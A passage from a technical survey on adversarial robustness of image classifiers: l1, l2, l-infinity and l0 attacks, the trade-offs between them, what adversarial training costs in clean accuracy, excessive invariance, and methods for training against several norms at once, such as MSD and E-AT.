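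Sometimes one change reduces both penalties. Suppose a third classifier has all of B's weights and also puts a weight of 0.2 on each of 100 features that average zero in both classes. Removing these extra weights leaves the average margin unchanged, but cuts the sum of the weights from 30 to 10 and the largest weight from 0.2 to 0.1. Training against either attack can therefore improve resistance to both, until there is a trade-off between using a few strong features and using many weak ones. Something similar may explain why l-infinity training made CIFAR-10 networks slightly more robust to l1 attacks.

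### A setting where no classifier resists both

Tramèr and Boneh proved that l-infinity and l1 robustness can exclude each other even for non-linear classifiers. In their setting, the two labels are equally likely and each input has one strong feature and $d$ weak ones:

$$x_0 = \begin{cases} y & \text{with probability } p_0 \ge 0.5 \\ -y & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad x_1, \dots, x_d \sim \mathcal{N}(y\eta, 1), \qquad \eta = \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{d}}$$

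Each weak feature is mostly noise with a slight tilt towards the label, and the constant $\alpha$ sets how well the weak features together predict the label. With an l-infinity budget of $2\eta$ and an l1 budget of 2, every classifier's error, averaged over the two attacks, is provably at least 50%, which is the error from always predicting the same class.

With 400 weak features and $\alpha = 2$, for example, $\eta$ is 0.1 and the l-infinity budget is 0.2. A classifier that adds up the weak features has 97.7% clean accuracy. The l1 attack can lower the sum by only 2, which reduces accuracy to 97.1%, but the l-infinity attack can lower it by 80, which reduces accuracy to 2.3%. If a classifier uses only the strong feature, the l-infinity attack can't change that feature's sign, but the l1 attack can always reverse it.

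The proof compares two attacked inputs:

1. The l-infinity attacker takes a positive example and subtracts $2\eta$ from every weak feature. The weak features now look negative, and the strong feature is unchanged.
2. The l1 attacker takes a negative example and reverses its strong feature, which uses the full budget of 2. The strong feature now looks like that of a positive example, and the weak features still look negative.
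3. The two attacked inputs have exactly the same distribution but opposite labels, so any answer that is right for one is wrong for the other.

The same holds with the labels swapped, so the classifier's accuracies under these two attacks add up to exactly 100%. Stronger attacks can only lower the total. The argument also extends to other pairs of dual norms.

The result depends on the budgets. Tramèr and Boneh considered a case with at least 200 weak features, $\alpha = 2$ and a strong feature that is right 97.7% of the time. They reduced the l-infinity budget to $1.5\eta$, raised the l1 budget to 3, and built a classifier that is at least 65% accurate when the attacker can choose either attack for each input. The classifier uses only the sign of the strong feature, which limits the damage no matter how far the attacker moves that feature. No linear classifier can do better than chance in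 this setting. An attacker who combines two thirds of the l-infinity budget with a third of the l1 budget can still reduce every classifier to chance, because this combination removes all information about the label.

Tramèr and Boneh acknowledge that such distributions are much simpler than real data. Pixels in photographs are not independent, and the usual budgets don't make images of two classes indistinguishable, since a person can still recognise the object after either attack. The theorem's limit also doesn't apply to CIFAR-10 at those budgets. In *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single lp-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, Croce and Hein (2021) trained a small network against l1 attacks and measured 59.5% accuracy under l1 attack and 22.1% under l-infinity attack. The average is about 41%, compared with 10% for always predicting the same class. The theorem shows that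 a conflict is possible, but not how severe it is for images.

### What robustness to both implies

A model that resists both l1 and l-infinity attacks also has some protection against attacks in the norms between them. Croce and Hein (2019) calculated how much in *Provable robustness against all adversarial lp-perturbations for p≥1*.

For a linear classifier, the l2 case takes only a few lines. Scale the weights so that the margin is 1. To resist l-infinity attacks of size $\epsilon_\infty$, the sum of the weights can be at most $1/\epsilon_\infty$. To resist l1 attacks of size $\epsilon_1$, the largest weight can be at most $1/\epsilon_1$. It follows that

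$$\|w\|_2^2 = \sum_i w_i^2 \;\le\; \max_i |w_i| \sum_i |w_i| \;\le\; \frac{1}{\epsilon_1 \epsilon_\infty}$$

The l2 distance to the boundary is $1/\|w\|_2$, so it is at least $\sqrt{\epsilon_1 \epsilon_\infty}$. With the usual CIFAR-10 budgets of $\epsilon_1 = 12$ and $\epsilon_\infty = 8/255$, this lower bound is about 0.61, which is more than the usual l2 budget of 0.5. Croce and Hein's formula, which covers every norm between l1 and l-infinity, gives nearly the same value.

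A linear boundary divides the space into two halves. If all the allowed l1 and l-infinity perturbations lie in the correct half, so does every point on a straight line between any two of them. A general classifier could make errors at those intermediate points, so its robustness to both attacks guarantees an l2 distance of only about 0.22.

Deep networks with ReLU activations, which replace negative values with zero, fall between these cases. Such a network is linear within each of many small regions of the input space. Croce and Hein proved that the stronger guarantee holds around an input, but only within limits set by the input's distances to the region's edges and the decision boundary. They therefore added a training penalty that pushes both away from the training examples. The method produced the first networks with proven robustness for every norm from l1 to l-infinity, but it works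 only for small networks and fairly small perturbations.

The linear prediction seems to hold beyond those provable cases. In their 2021 paper, Croce and Hein fine-tuned a ResNet-18 with several pairs of l1 and l-infinity budgets, keeping the product of the two budgets constant so that the linear calculation predicted the same l2 distance, about 0.6, for every pair. The guarantee for general classifiers ranged from 0.13 to 0.44, but the measured l2 robustness was similar for all the pairs, as the linear calculation predicts. But all the models started from the same l-infinity-trained network, which already resisted l2 attacks fairly well, so they amount to only one test of the idea.

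### l1 as a stand-in for l0

A linear function has the same maximum over a set as over the smallest convex set that contains it. For the l0 budget, that convex set is the l1-like shape that Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen described. A linear classifier therefore resists every perturbation in this shape exactly when it resists every allowed l0 change.

The best l1 step that Croce and Hein found in *Mind the Box* resembles an l0 attack because it pushes a few values to the ends of their ranges. The two attacks can still choose different values, since an l1 attacker considers only the size of each weight, while an l0 attacker also considers how far each value can move.

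This explains why l1 training protects against l0 attacks better than l2 or l-infinity training does. In Croce and Hein's tests of larger CIFAR-10 networks, accuracy under an l0 attack was 40.9% after l1 training, 13.2% after l2 training and 7.3% after l-infinity training. The l0 figures in the previous section come from a different attack but give the same ranking.

The usual budgets also limit this protection. An l1 budget of 12 allows only four pixels to change from black to white, while the l0 attacks in the previous section could change 20. Networks are also less likely to behave linearly over such large changes than over the small ones in an l-infinity attack.

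### Truncating extreme terms

Theory also suggests changing the classifier itself to resist l0 attacks. A linear score adds the terms $w_i x_i$, and if feature values have no limits, an attacker can make one term large enough to change the prediction. Truncation drops the $k$ largest and $k$ smallest terms and adds the rest, where $k$ is the number of features the attacker may change.

If an attacker sets one of classifier B's features to −1,000, that feature's term becomes −100 and the ordinary sum falls from 1 to about −99. With $k = 1$, truncation removes that term and one of the normal 0.01 terms, and the remaining 98 add up to 0.98. Truncation works only when the evidence is spread over many features. It would make classifier A useless by removing its only nonzero term, which is also its largest.

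Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani (2022), in *Binary Classification Under ℓ0 Attacks for General Noise Distribution*, studied inputs with $d$ equally weak features. Each feature has a mean of $yc/\sqrt{d}$ for some constant $c$, plus independent noise from a known, smooth distribution. As $d$ grows, they found a sharp change when the number of altered features is around $\sqrt{d}$:

- If the attacker can change far fewer features than this, a truncated classifier has almost the same error as the best possible classifier without an attack. Robustness then costs no clean accuracy.
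- If the attacker can change far more, no classifier does better than guessing.

Each feature has nearly the same distribution in both classes, and the part that differs is proportional to $1/\sqrt{d}$. The attacker can therefore hide the label by altering about $\sqrt{d}$ of the $d$ features, or roughly 100 out of 10,000. If the attacker alters fewer, truncation discards extreme values, and altered features that look normal can't move the total by much.

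Real features are not all equally useful. In *Efficient and Robust Classification for Sparse Attacks*, Beliaev, Hassani and colleagues (2022) allowed feature strengths to differ but assumed independent Gaussian noise. They proved that a truncated linear classifier with the best weights can tolerate nearly as large an attack as any classifier, again for very large $d$. Adversarial training is used to find those weights, and it can give zero weight to features that would be easy to exploit.

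In tests on MNIST and CIFAR, adversarial training alone failed against l0 attacks, but adding truncation to the first layer made the networks much more robust. Zhong and Liu later obtained substantial robustness without truncation by training with a stronger attack, so the earlier failure was probably due partly to the weaker attack used in training.

These proofs assume that the data distribution is known. *Generalization Properties of Adversarial Training for ℓ0-Bounded Adversarial Attacks* (Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani, 2024) removes that assumption for truncated linear classifiers. If the attack used in training always finds the worst change, the trained classifier's robust error approaches that of the best classifier of this type as the number of training examples $n$ grows, whatever the distribution. Ignoring logarithms, the gap is at most of order $\sqrt{dk/n}$, where $d$ is the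 number of input values and $k$ is the number the attacker can change. For CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 input values, and 20 changes, $dk$ is 61,440. This is more than the 50,000 training images, so the bound is probably too loose to be useful at that scale.

### How far the linear account explains deep networks

In a deep network, the gradient with respect to the input takes the place of the weights, and it changes from one input to another. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, proved a version of the dual-norm result for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. As the network and the dataset grow and the budget shrinks to zero, training selects an accurate classifier that minimises

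$$\text{average of } \|\nabla f(x)\|_* \;+\; \alpha \times \text{complexity of } f$$

where $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the dual norm and $\alpha$ is a constant that depends on how strongly training penalises large weights. For l-infinity attacks, the first term is the average sum of the gradient's absolute values. In a linear classifier it reduces to the sum of the weights' sizes. The proof uses a training objective close to TRADES, which matches ordinary adversarial training only for certain losses, and it doesn't cover a fixed budget such as 8/255.

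In their experiments, l-infinity training did lower this sum and make the gradients sparser. When gradients are sparse, a few pixels have most of the influence, which gives an l0 attacker good targets.

Duhme and colleagues measured attacks rather than gradients. They trained nine image classifiers on four datasets against a mixture of attacks, with $p$ drawn at random between 1 and 2. They set each attack's budget so that the attack reduced accuracy to a third of its clean value. After adversarial training, attacks with $p$ near 1 generally had to change many more pixels, and for some models almost the whole image. The linear account predicts this, because this training penalises large weights and makes the model more like classifier B.

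Larger budgets could also produce this result. A more robust model needs a stronger attack to reach the target accuracy, and each pixel can change only by a limited amount, so the attack has to change more pixels. The sparsity also depended on the algorithm. Attacks were sparsest at around $p = 1.3$, although in theory they should be sparsest at $p = 1$. Duhme and colleagues attribute this mainly to the different attack used at $p = 1$.

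Networks can also become robust in ways that no linear model can. Tramèr and Boneh examined the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained with an l-infinity budget of 0.3. Its first layer had learned three filters that respond only when a pixel rises above roughly 0.3 or 0.7. Most MNIST pixels are 0 or 1, so the l-infinity attack can't push them across either threshold, but changing a single pixel from black to white crosses both. This may be why l-infinity training halved the number of pixels needed to fool the network.

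The thresholds also make this weakness harder to find with gradient attacks. When a pixel is black, the filters are off and their gradient is zero, so the gradient gives little information about which pixels to change. This helps explain why the Boundary Attack, which uses no gradients, fooled this network far more often than DeepFool did.

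## How much clean accuracy does each threat model cost?

On CIFAR-10, adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by anywhere from 0 to about 18 points. The drop depends on the norm, the network, the training images, the loss function and the size of the perturbation budget, and few experiments change only one of these.

The table shows clean accuracies for CIFAR-10 models that Zhong and Liu used in their l0 tests. It separates the small networks (ResNet-18 and PreActResNet-18) from the larger WideResNet-28-10s. The accuracy for the undefended WideResNet comes from RobustBench.

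| Trained to resist | Small networks | WideResNet-28-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93.9% | 94.8% |
| l-infinity, 8/255 | 84.6%, 87.4% | 92.2%, 92.4% |
| l2, 0.5 | 89.8%, 90.6% | 91.8%, 95.2% |
| l1, 12 | 76.2%, 80.7% | no figure |
| l0, 20 pixels (Sparse-PGD) | 84.5%, 89.8% | no figure |

Training against l1 attacks loses the most clean accuracy, 13 to 18 points, and l2 training loses the least, but network size and training data may explain part of the difference. The l1 and l0 models are all small networks, and among the l-infinity models, the WideResNets are 5 to 8 points more accurate than the small networks. Several of the l-infinity and l2 models were also trained on generated images, which Zhong and Liu don't mention using for their l0 models.

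The choice of loss function can affect clean accuracy more than the choice of norm. The lower l0 figure comes from plain adversarial training and the higher one from TRADES. Zhong and Liu also trained two PreActResNet-18s with PGD0, the weaker l0 attack. The model trained with TRADES reached 90.0% clean accuracy, compared with 77.5% for the one trained with plain adversarial training.

The l1 figures may overstate the loss of clean accuracy. The model with 80.7% clean accuracy was trained on l1-APGD attacks with a budget of 12, but Croce and Hein reported 87.1% for a small network trained with the same attack and budget. Shirian and colleagues tested a model from Croce and Hein, and it classified 8,706 of the 10,000 clean test images correctly, which supports the higher figure. The reason for the six-point gap is unclear. Going by the higher figure, l1 training lowers clean accuracy by about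 7 points, roughly the same loss as for the better of the two small l-infinity models.

Two pairs of models allow a fairer comparison of norms, because the models in each pair share an architecture and a training method. A ResNet-18 trained with PORT had 84.6% clean accuracy after l-infinity training and 89.8% after l2 training. A WideResNet trained with images from a strong diffusion model had 92.4% with l-infinity and 95.2% with l2. Clean accuracy was 3 to 5 points higher with l2, as one would expect from its weaker budget.

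On CIFAR-100, the norms rank differently by clean accuracy than on CIFAR-10. The undefended network has 74.3% clean accuracy, and the small l-infinity models have 56.9% and 61.5%. The l1 models are slightly higher, at 59.4% and 63.2%, but their budget is only 6, half the CIFAR-10 value. Zhong and Liu's own l0 models, trained to resist 10-pixel changes, reach 67.0% and 70.9%.

Bunzel compared robust models with undefended ones of the same or a similar architecture, and still found that the robust models had substantially lower clean accuracy.

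### How the cost grows with the budget

The effect of the budget is easier to isolate. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, measured the clean accuracy of existing ImageNet models that all use the ResNet-50 architecture. One series differs in the l-infinity budget used in training:

| Training budget | Clean accuracy | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.90% | none |
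| 0.5/255 | 73.75% | 2.2 |
| 1/255 | 72.13% | 3.8 |
| 2/255 | 69.13% | 6.8 |
| 4/255 | 63.94% | 12.0 |
| 8/255 | 54.55% | 21.4 |

Each doubling of the budget multiplies the loss by about 1.8, so the loss grows almost in proportion to the budget.

A second series uses l2 budgets. Training at a budget of 0.05 lowered clean accuracy by 0.3 points, compared with 5.4 points at 1, 13.0 at 3 and 19.8 at 5. An l2 budget of 3 therefore lowers accuracy slightly more than an l-infinity budget of 4/255, while an l2 budget of 1 lowers it less than half as much as that l-infinity budget. Which norm lowers accuracy more depends on the budgets compared.

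*SORA* (2026) compares fast training methods on CIFAR-10 at four l-infinity budgets. Its own method, also named SORA, adapts the size of the attack steps, while N-FGSM adds noise before a one-step attack. The table gives clean accuracy, with accuracy under 10-step PGD in brackets:

| Method | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 87.4% (66.4%) | 79.1% (48.7%) | 69.4% (37.5%) | 61.2% (29.2%) |
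| SORA | 87.9% (66.9%) | 79.9% (48.6%) | 72.2% (37.3%) | 67.7% (27.1%) |
| ATAS | 90.6% (61.5%) | 87.3% (41.9%) | 86.9% (12.1%) | 83.9% (8.9%) |

N-FGSM loses 8 to 10 points of clean accuracy with each increase in the budget. ATAS seems to lose much less, but it provides little robustness at the two larger budgets. For a fourth method, MultiGrad, clean accuracy even rose from 73.5% to 74.9% as the budget increased from 12/255 to 16/255, while robust accuracy fell from 36.7% to zero. High clean accuracy after adversarial training can therefore be a sign that the training failed. The robust accuracies in the table come from a 10-step attack, which is fairly weak, so the true values are probably lower.

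Clean accuracy did not fall steadily as the l0 budget grew. Zhong and Liu trained separate CIFAR-10 models to resist changes to 10, 15 and 20 pixels. With TRADES, clean accuracy was 89.8%, 90.3% and 89.8%, while robust accuracy against attacks with the same budget fell from 71.6% to 61.7%. With plain adversarial training, clean accuracy was 86.4%, 80.9% and 84.5%. Zhong and Liu describe the plain version as relatively unstable, which may explain the dip at 15 pixels. The largest budget is only twice the smallest, so a wider range might still show clean accuracy falling as the budget grows.

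### Where training costs little or nothing

On ImageNet-100, Zhong and Liu's l0-trained model had higher clean accuracy than the undefended one, 86.2% against 83.0%. The difference is 16 of 500 test images, so it could be chance. The same kind of network scored lower than the undefended model after other training against sparse attacks, with 80.0% to 81.6% after training against rows or patches and 76.0% after training with PGD0.

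If the gain is real, the small budget relative to the image size may help explain it. The training attack could change 1,200 pixels, only 2.4% of the image, compared with almost 12% on CIFAR-10. Changing so few pixels may work like ordinary data augmentation, in which developers vary the training images so that the model doesn't depend on small details. Sparse-PGD also stops as soon as it causes an error, so its training examples are often weaker than the budget allows.

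On German traffic signs, the l0-trained model had 99.8% clean accuracy and the undefended model had 99.9%, a difference of one image in a test set of 1,000.

Adversarial training also barely lowers clean accuracy on MNIST. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) reports 99.48% clean accuracy for an undefended network, 99.46% after training with 40-step attacks and 99.43% after training with 3-step attacks. The paper suggests that the task may be too easy to show a loss, since every model is close to 100%.

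A network that is accurate without a defence can still lose a lot of clean accuracy when it is adversarially trained. Undefended networks had about 95% accuracy on the event-camera gestures, but training against retiming lowered that by more than 20 points. The malware detectors tested with σ-binary lost only 1 to 3 points after adversarial training.

### Is the loss unavoidable?

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019) that some of the loss of clean accuracy can come from the data itself. Their example has one strong feature and many weak ones, like the data in Tramèr and Boneh's later proof about l1 and l-infinity attacks.

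With 400 weak features and an l-infinity budget of 0.2, as before, a classifier that adds up the weak features has 97.7% clean accuracy but only 2.3% under attack. If the strong feature matches the label 90% of the time, a classifier that uses only that feature has 90% accuracy with or without the attack, so its clean accuracy is 7.7 points lower.

No other classifier can avoid the trade-off:

1. The attacker takes a positive example whose strong feature is correct and shifts its weak features by 0.2.
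2. The result has the same distribution as clean negative examples whose strong feature is wrong.
3. A classifier that labels such an input correctly in one case must therefore label it incorrectly in the other.
4. Examples with a correct strong feature are nine times as common as those with a wrong one, so robust accuracy can be at most nine times the clean error rate.

If $p$ is the probability that the strong feature is correct, the general limit is

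$$\text{robust accuracy} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,(1 - \text{clean accuracy})$$

With $p = 0.9$, a classifier with 97.7% clean accuracy can have at most about 21% robust accuracy. More training data would not help, because the limit applies even to a classifier built with full knowledge of the distribution. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, gives the general principle that a robust model can use only features that still predict the label after the allowed perturbation. The features it has to give up may be the ones that make an ordinary model accurate.

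Experiments on artificial data show the same kind of loss. In *Understanding the Impact of Adversarial Robustness on Accuracy Disparity* (2022), an ordinary classifier had 100% accuracy on data with Gaussian noise. Robust classifiers had 90%, 84% and 82% clean accuracy at l-infinity budgets of 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and 96%, 90% and 87% at l2 budgets of 2.5, 3.75 and 5. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) proves, for a simplified model of the data, that no classifier has useful robust accuracy once the budget exceeds the strength of the signal that distinguishes the classes.

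*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argues that this trade-off is not inevitable on standard image datasets, because their classes are too far apart for an attacker with the usual budget to make inputs from one class look like inputs from another. The attacker can do this in the example from Tsipras and colleagues.

Suppose that any two images from different classes differ by more than $2\epsilon$ in at least one pixel value. After an attack with an l-infinity budget of $\epsilon$, an image is within $\epsilon$ of the original and more than $\epsilon$ away from every image in another class. A classifier that gives each image the label of the nearest original image would therefore be right on every image, clean or attacked. But it would need a labeled copy of every possible original image, and a real model has only a limited training set. On this view, the loss of clean accuracy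 comes from too little data and from training methods that don't find a suitable classifier. The paper recommends methods that generalize well and also limit how quickly the model's output changes as the input changes.

The effect of training methods supports this view. Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist++*, trained the same ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with several methods and an l-infinity budget of 8/255:

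| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 84.32% | 44.37% |
| Average of the clean and adversarial losses | 87.34% | 40.06% |
| TRADES with a weight of 1 | 87.88% | 40.32% |
| Generalist-D | 89.09% | 46.07% |

TRADES and averaging the losses both gain clean accuracy by giving up robustness, but Generalist-D improves clean accuracy and robustness together. It trains one copy of the network on clean images and another on attacked images, and keeps a running average of their parameters. Later in training, it periodically copies this average back into both networks. The final model is the same size as the others.

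The gain was smaller on ImageNet. Plain adversarial training of a ResNet-50 at 4/255 gave 64.02% clean accuracy, and Generalist-D gave 65.48%. That is still about 10 points below the undefended ResNet-50 in Krumpl and colleagues' tests.

More data also helps, as the generated images for CIFAR-10 showed. The RobustBench record holder is almost as accurate as an undefended network on clean images, but it is still 20 points less accurate under attack. If the classes are separated, a much better classifier exists, but the argument doesn't show how much data a network would need to learn it. ImageNet offers little evidence on this question so far, because 29 of the 30 robust models in Bunzel's comparison used no extra training data.

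### A cost that clean accuracy doesn't measure

A model can also become too insensitive to changes in its input. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) gives the extreme example of a classifier that labels every input the same way. No attack can change its answer, but it also ignores changes that turn one digit into another. A more realistic example is an MNIST classifier that rounds each pixel to black or white. After rounding, a 1 and a 4 that look very different to a person can become identical.

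Robust accuracy can count this failure as a success, because it is scored as if no change within the budget alters the correct label. Clean accuracy doesn't measure the failure either, since the test set contains no altered digits.

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) measured the problem by making small changes to images that alter what people see. In one example, changing only 20 pixels turns a 3 into a 5.

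The l0 attack searched the training set for a digit of another class that closely matched the original, allowing for small rotations, shifts and changes of size. It then copied only the groups of pixels that seemed necessary to change the digit's identity. The l-infinity attack moved every pixel towards a digit of another class, as far as the budget allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand.

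Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of which were unaltered. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a new label. The automatic l0 attack succeeded on 55 of 100 digits, changing an average of 25.9 pixels in the successful cases. The automatic l-infinity attack succeeded on 21% of digits at a budget of 0.3 and 37% at 0.4, while changes made by hand succeeded on 88% at 0.4.

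Tramèr and colleagues then tested several networks on the digits whose label had changed. All the networks agreed with people on 99% of unaltered digits, but their agreement on the altered ones was much lower:

| Network | l0 changes | l-infinity, 0.3 | l-infinity, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Trained against l-infinity, 0.3 | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| Trained against l2, 2 | 27% | 5% | 19% |
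| A defence designed for l0 | 38% | 19% | 27% |
| A defence that rounds each pixel | 47% | 0% | 8% |

Every defended network did worse than the undefended one. Some of the changes exceed the budget the defence was built for, so those results don't contradict its claims. The results at 0.3 are also rough, because only about a fifth of the 100 digits changed their label. But Tramèr and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained one architecture with a range of budgets. Networks trained with larger l-infinity or l1 budgets were more likely to miss a change of digit, and even l-infinity budgets below 0.1 had some effect.

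One MNIST model had this problem despite a proven robust accuracy of at least 87% at an l-infinity budget of 0.4. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed the original label even where people no longer considered that label right. On the 100 automatically altered digits, the model's output matched the original label 96% of the time and the human labellers' choice 63% of the time. On the digits altered by hand, it matched the human labellers' choice 12% of the time.

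A model can have high clean and robust accuracy even if its predictions stay the same when the true label changes. Suppose the true label is the sign of a feature that is always +0.5 or −0.5. A second feature, always +1 or −1, matches that sign in 99% of the dataset but has no real connection to the label. With an l-infinity budget of 0.99, an attacker can reverse the first feature but not the second, so robust training produces a model that relies on the second. This model has 99% clean accuracy and 99% measured robust accuracy, but a change of more than 0.5 can reverse the first feature, and therefore the true label, without changing the model's prediction. In MNIST, the number of bright pixels may be like the second feature, because it helps to identify an 8 in this dataset but is of little use for identifying 8s in general.

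Rotating and shifting the training digits before attacking them made the networks' labels match people's more often. But with large training budgets, their labels still matched less often than an undefended network's.

The human study covered only MNIST, where a budget of 0.3 is nearly ten times the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues cite other work in which l-infinity changes of 25/255 misled people labelling CIFAR-10 images and changes of 32/255 could turn one class into another. The problem is therefore probably smaller at 8/255, but it could become serious if researchers train with much larger budgets.

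Choosing a different norm would not solve this problem. In one ImageNet photograph, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple changes the image by the same l2 distance as adding random noise that leaves the bird recognizable. A model whose prediction stayed the same under every change of that size would still label the image a goldfinch after the replacement. Tramèr and colleagues proved that finding a distance measure that always matches human judgement is as hard as building a perfect classifier.

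## Can one model be trained to resist all of them?

Training against several kinds of attack at once gives a model some resistance to each of them. On CIFAR-10, a small network trained this way can classify about 44% of test images correctly whether the attack is l1, l2 or l-infinity. The same network reaches at most 22% when trained against only one of the three.

These percentages are union accuracies. Union accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly under every one of several threat models. It describes an attacker who can choose the most damaging kind of change for each input. Suppose a test on ten images gives these results:

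| Attack | Images still classified correctly | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | 1 to 6 | 60% |
| l2 | 3 to 8 | 60% |
| l1 | 5 to 10 | 60% |
| Whichever works best | 5 and 6 | 20% |

Union accuracy can't exceed the lowest single-norm accuracy, and it is lower if different attacks succeed on different images. In practice, the attacks usually succeed on many of the same images. Tramèr and Boneh found that for most inputs their models resisted either every attack or none, which suggests that some images are easier to classify robustly.

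Combining specialised models doesn't necessarily help. Tramèr and Boneh point out that an ensemble of two classifiers, each robust to a different kind of attack, may resist neither kind.

### Averaging over the attacks or taking the worst

Tramèr and Boneh proposed two training methods that run a separate attack for each norm on every training image. The "avg" method trains on all the resulting images and averages their losses, while the "max" method trains only on the one with the highest loss.

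The computation grows in proportion to the number of norms. In *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models*, Croce and Hein (2021) timed both methods with three norms on a small CIFAR-10 network. One pass through the training set took 479 seconds with avg and 466 with max, compared with 151 for l-infinity training alone.

On MNIST, with budgets of 0.3 for l-infinity, 2 for l2 and 10 for l1, Tramèr and Boneh measured a union accuracy of 49.9% for avg and 52.4% for max. Networks trained against a single norm reached 91.1%, 71.8% and 78.5%, respectively, under attacks in that norm, so a network that matched all three would have a union accuracy of at most 71.8%.

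Gradient masking was part of the problem. Both networks learned the same kind of threshold filters as the l-infinity-trained MNIST network described earlier. The max network kept 75.7% accuracy under l2 PGD but only 59.7% under the Boundary Attack, which doesn't use gradients. Training had therefore reduced the loss partly by making the training attacks fail.

The methods worked better on CIFAR-10, with smaller budgets of 4/255 for l-infinity and about 7.8 for l1. Max reached a union accuracy of 61.1%, about 5 points below the best possible result of 66.2%. Its clean accuracy was 91.2%, between the 90.8% of the l1-trained network and the 92.0% of the l-infinity-trained one.

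### Choosing the norm at each step

Avg and max run each attack separately from start to finish. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, combined them into a single attack called multi steepest descent (MSD). Each attack step works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient at the current perturbed image.
2. Use it to make three candidate steps, one for each norm.
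3. Project each candidate back into its own budget and measure the loss.
4. Keep the candidate with the highest loss and continue from there.

The candidates share one gradient, so only the loss has to be measured separately for each. Croce and Hein timed MSD at 306 seconds per pass, about twice as long as single-norm training.

On MNIST, with the same budgets as Tramèr and Boneh, Maini and colleagues measured a union accuracy of 58.4% for MSD, 42.1% for max and 34.9% for avg. On CIFAR-10, with budgets of 0.03 for l-infinity, 0.5 for l2 and 12 for l1, they measured 47.0% for MSD, 34.9% for max and 40.6% for avg. MSD was also easier to tune. On MNIST, about 40% of the MSD settings they tried gave more than 50% union accuracy, while only 10% of the max settings gave more than 40%.

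MSD's advantage over max disappeared when Croce and Hein used both methods to train CIFAR-10 models with almost the same budgets. Max reached 44.0% and MSD 43.9%. The earlier gap may therefore have come from the tuning or the attacks used rather than from switching norms during the attack.

### Training on only l1 and l-infinity

Croce and Hein's own method, extreme norms adversarial training (E-AT), leaves out the l2 attack. It relies on the linear calculation described earlier, in which a model that resists l1 and l-infinity attacks at the usual budgets also resists l2 attacks of up to about 0.61.

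E-AT picks either l1 or l-infinity for each batch and runs only that attack. If $e_1$ and $e_\infty$ are the model's recent error rates under the two attacks, the probability of picking l1 is

$$\frac{e_1}{e_1 + e_\infty}$$

When the error rate is 90% under l1 attacks and 50% under l-infinity attacks, E-AT trains on l1 attacks about 64% of the time. The error rates come from batches already attacked during training, so they need no extra computation. A pass takes 160 seconds, 6% longer than in l-infinity training.

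The table gives Croce and Hein's results for a PreActResNet-18 trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, with budgets of 8/255, 0.5 and 12. It also includes SAT, an earlier method that picks one of the three norms at random for each batch.

| Training | Clean | l-infinity | l2 | l1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity only | 84.0% | 48.1% | 59.7% | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| l2 only | 88.9% | 27.3% | 68.7% | 25.3% | 20.9% |
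| l1 only | 85.9% | 22.1% | 64.9% | 59.5% | 22.1% |
| SAT | 83.9% | 40.7% | 68.0% | 54.0% | 40.4% |
| Avg | 84.6% | 40.8% | 68.4% | 52.1% | 40.1% |
| Max | 80.4% | 45.7% | 66.0% | 48.6% | 44.0% |
| MSD | 81.1% | 44.9% | 65.9% | 49.5% | 43.9% |
| E-AT | 81.9% | 43.0% | 66.4% | 53.0% | 42.4% |

E-AT came within 2 points of the best union accuracy with about a third of the compute max needs. It had slightly higher l2 accuracy than max and MSD without training on l2 attacks.

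The multi-norm methods had clean accuracy between 3.6 points lower and 0.6 points higher than l-infinity training, and 4 to 9 points lower than l2 training. Max and MSD had the highest union accuracy and the lowest clean accuracy.

SAT has a higher average robust accuracy over the three norms than max (54.2% versus 53.4%), but max has the higher union accuracy. SAT's l1 and l2 results raise its average, but an attacker who can choose the norm would use l-infinity on most images.

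A model that already resists attacks in one norm needs little extra training to become more robust to attacks in others. Three passes of E-AT raised a large l-infinity-trained CIFAR-10 network's union accuracy from 8.1% to 51.2%, but lowered its l-infinity accuracy from 65.6% to 54.3%. On ImageNet, with budgets of 4/255, 2 and 255, a single pass raised a ResNet-50's union accuracy from 0.0% to 21.7% and lowered its clean accuracy from 62.9% to 58.0%.

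### RAMP and the choice of budgets

RAMP (Jiang and Singh, 2024) also trains the model to give similar outputs under attacks in different norms. Jin and colleagues describe this as aligning the distributions of the model's raw scores. Comparing the outputs requires at least two attacks on each image, so a training step should take more computation than one in E-AT.

Jin and colleagues combined RAMP with their own method, S2O, which adds a penalty for correlations between the network's weights. In ordinary l-infinity training, S2O lengthened each pass by about a fifth. They compared the methods on a PreActResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 at two sets of budgets:

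| Budgets (l-infinity, l2, l1) | Training | Clean | l-infinity | l2 | l1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255, 0.5, 12 | E-AT | 87.2% | 73.3% | 64.1% | 55.4% | 55.4% |
| 2/255, 0.5, 12 | Max | 85.6% | 72.1% | 63.6% | 56.4% | 56.4% |
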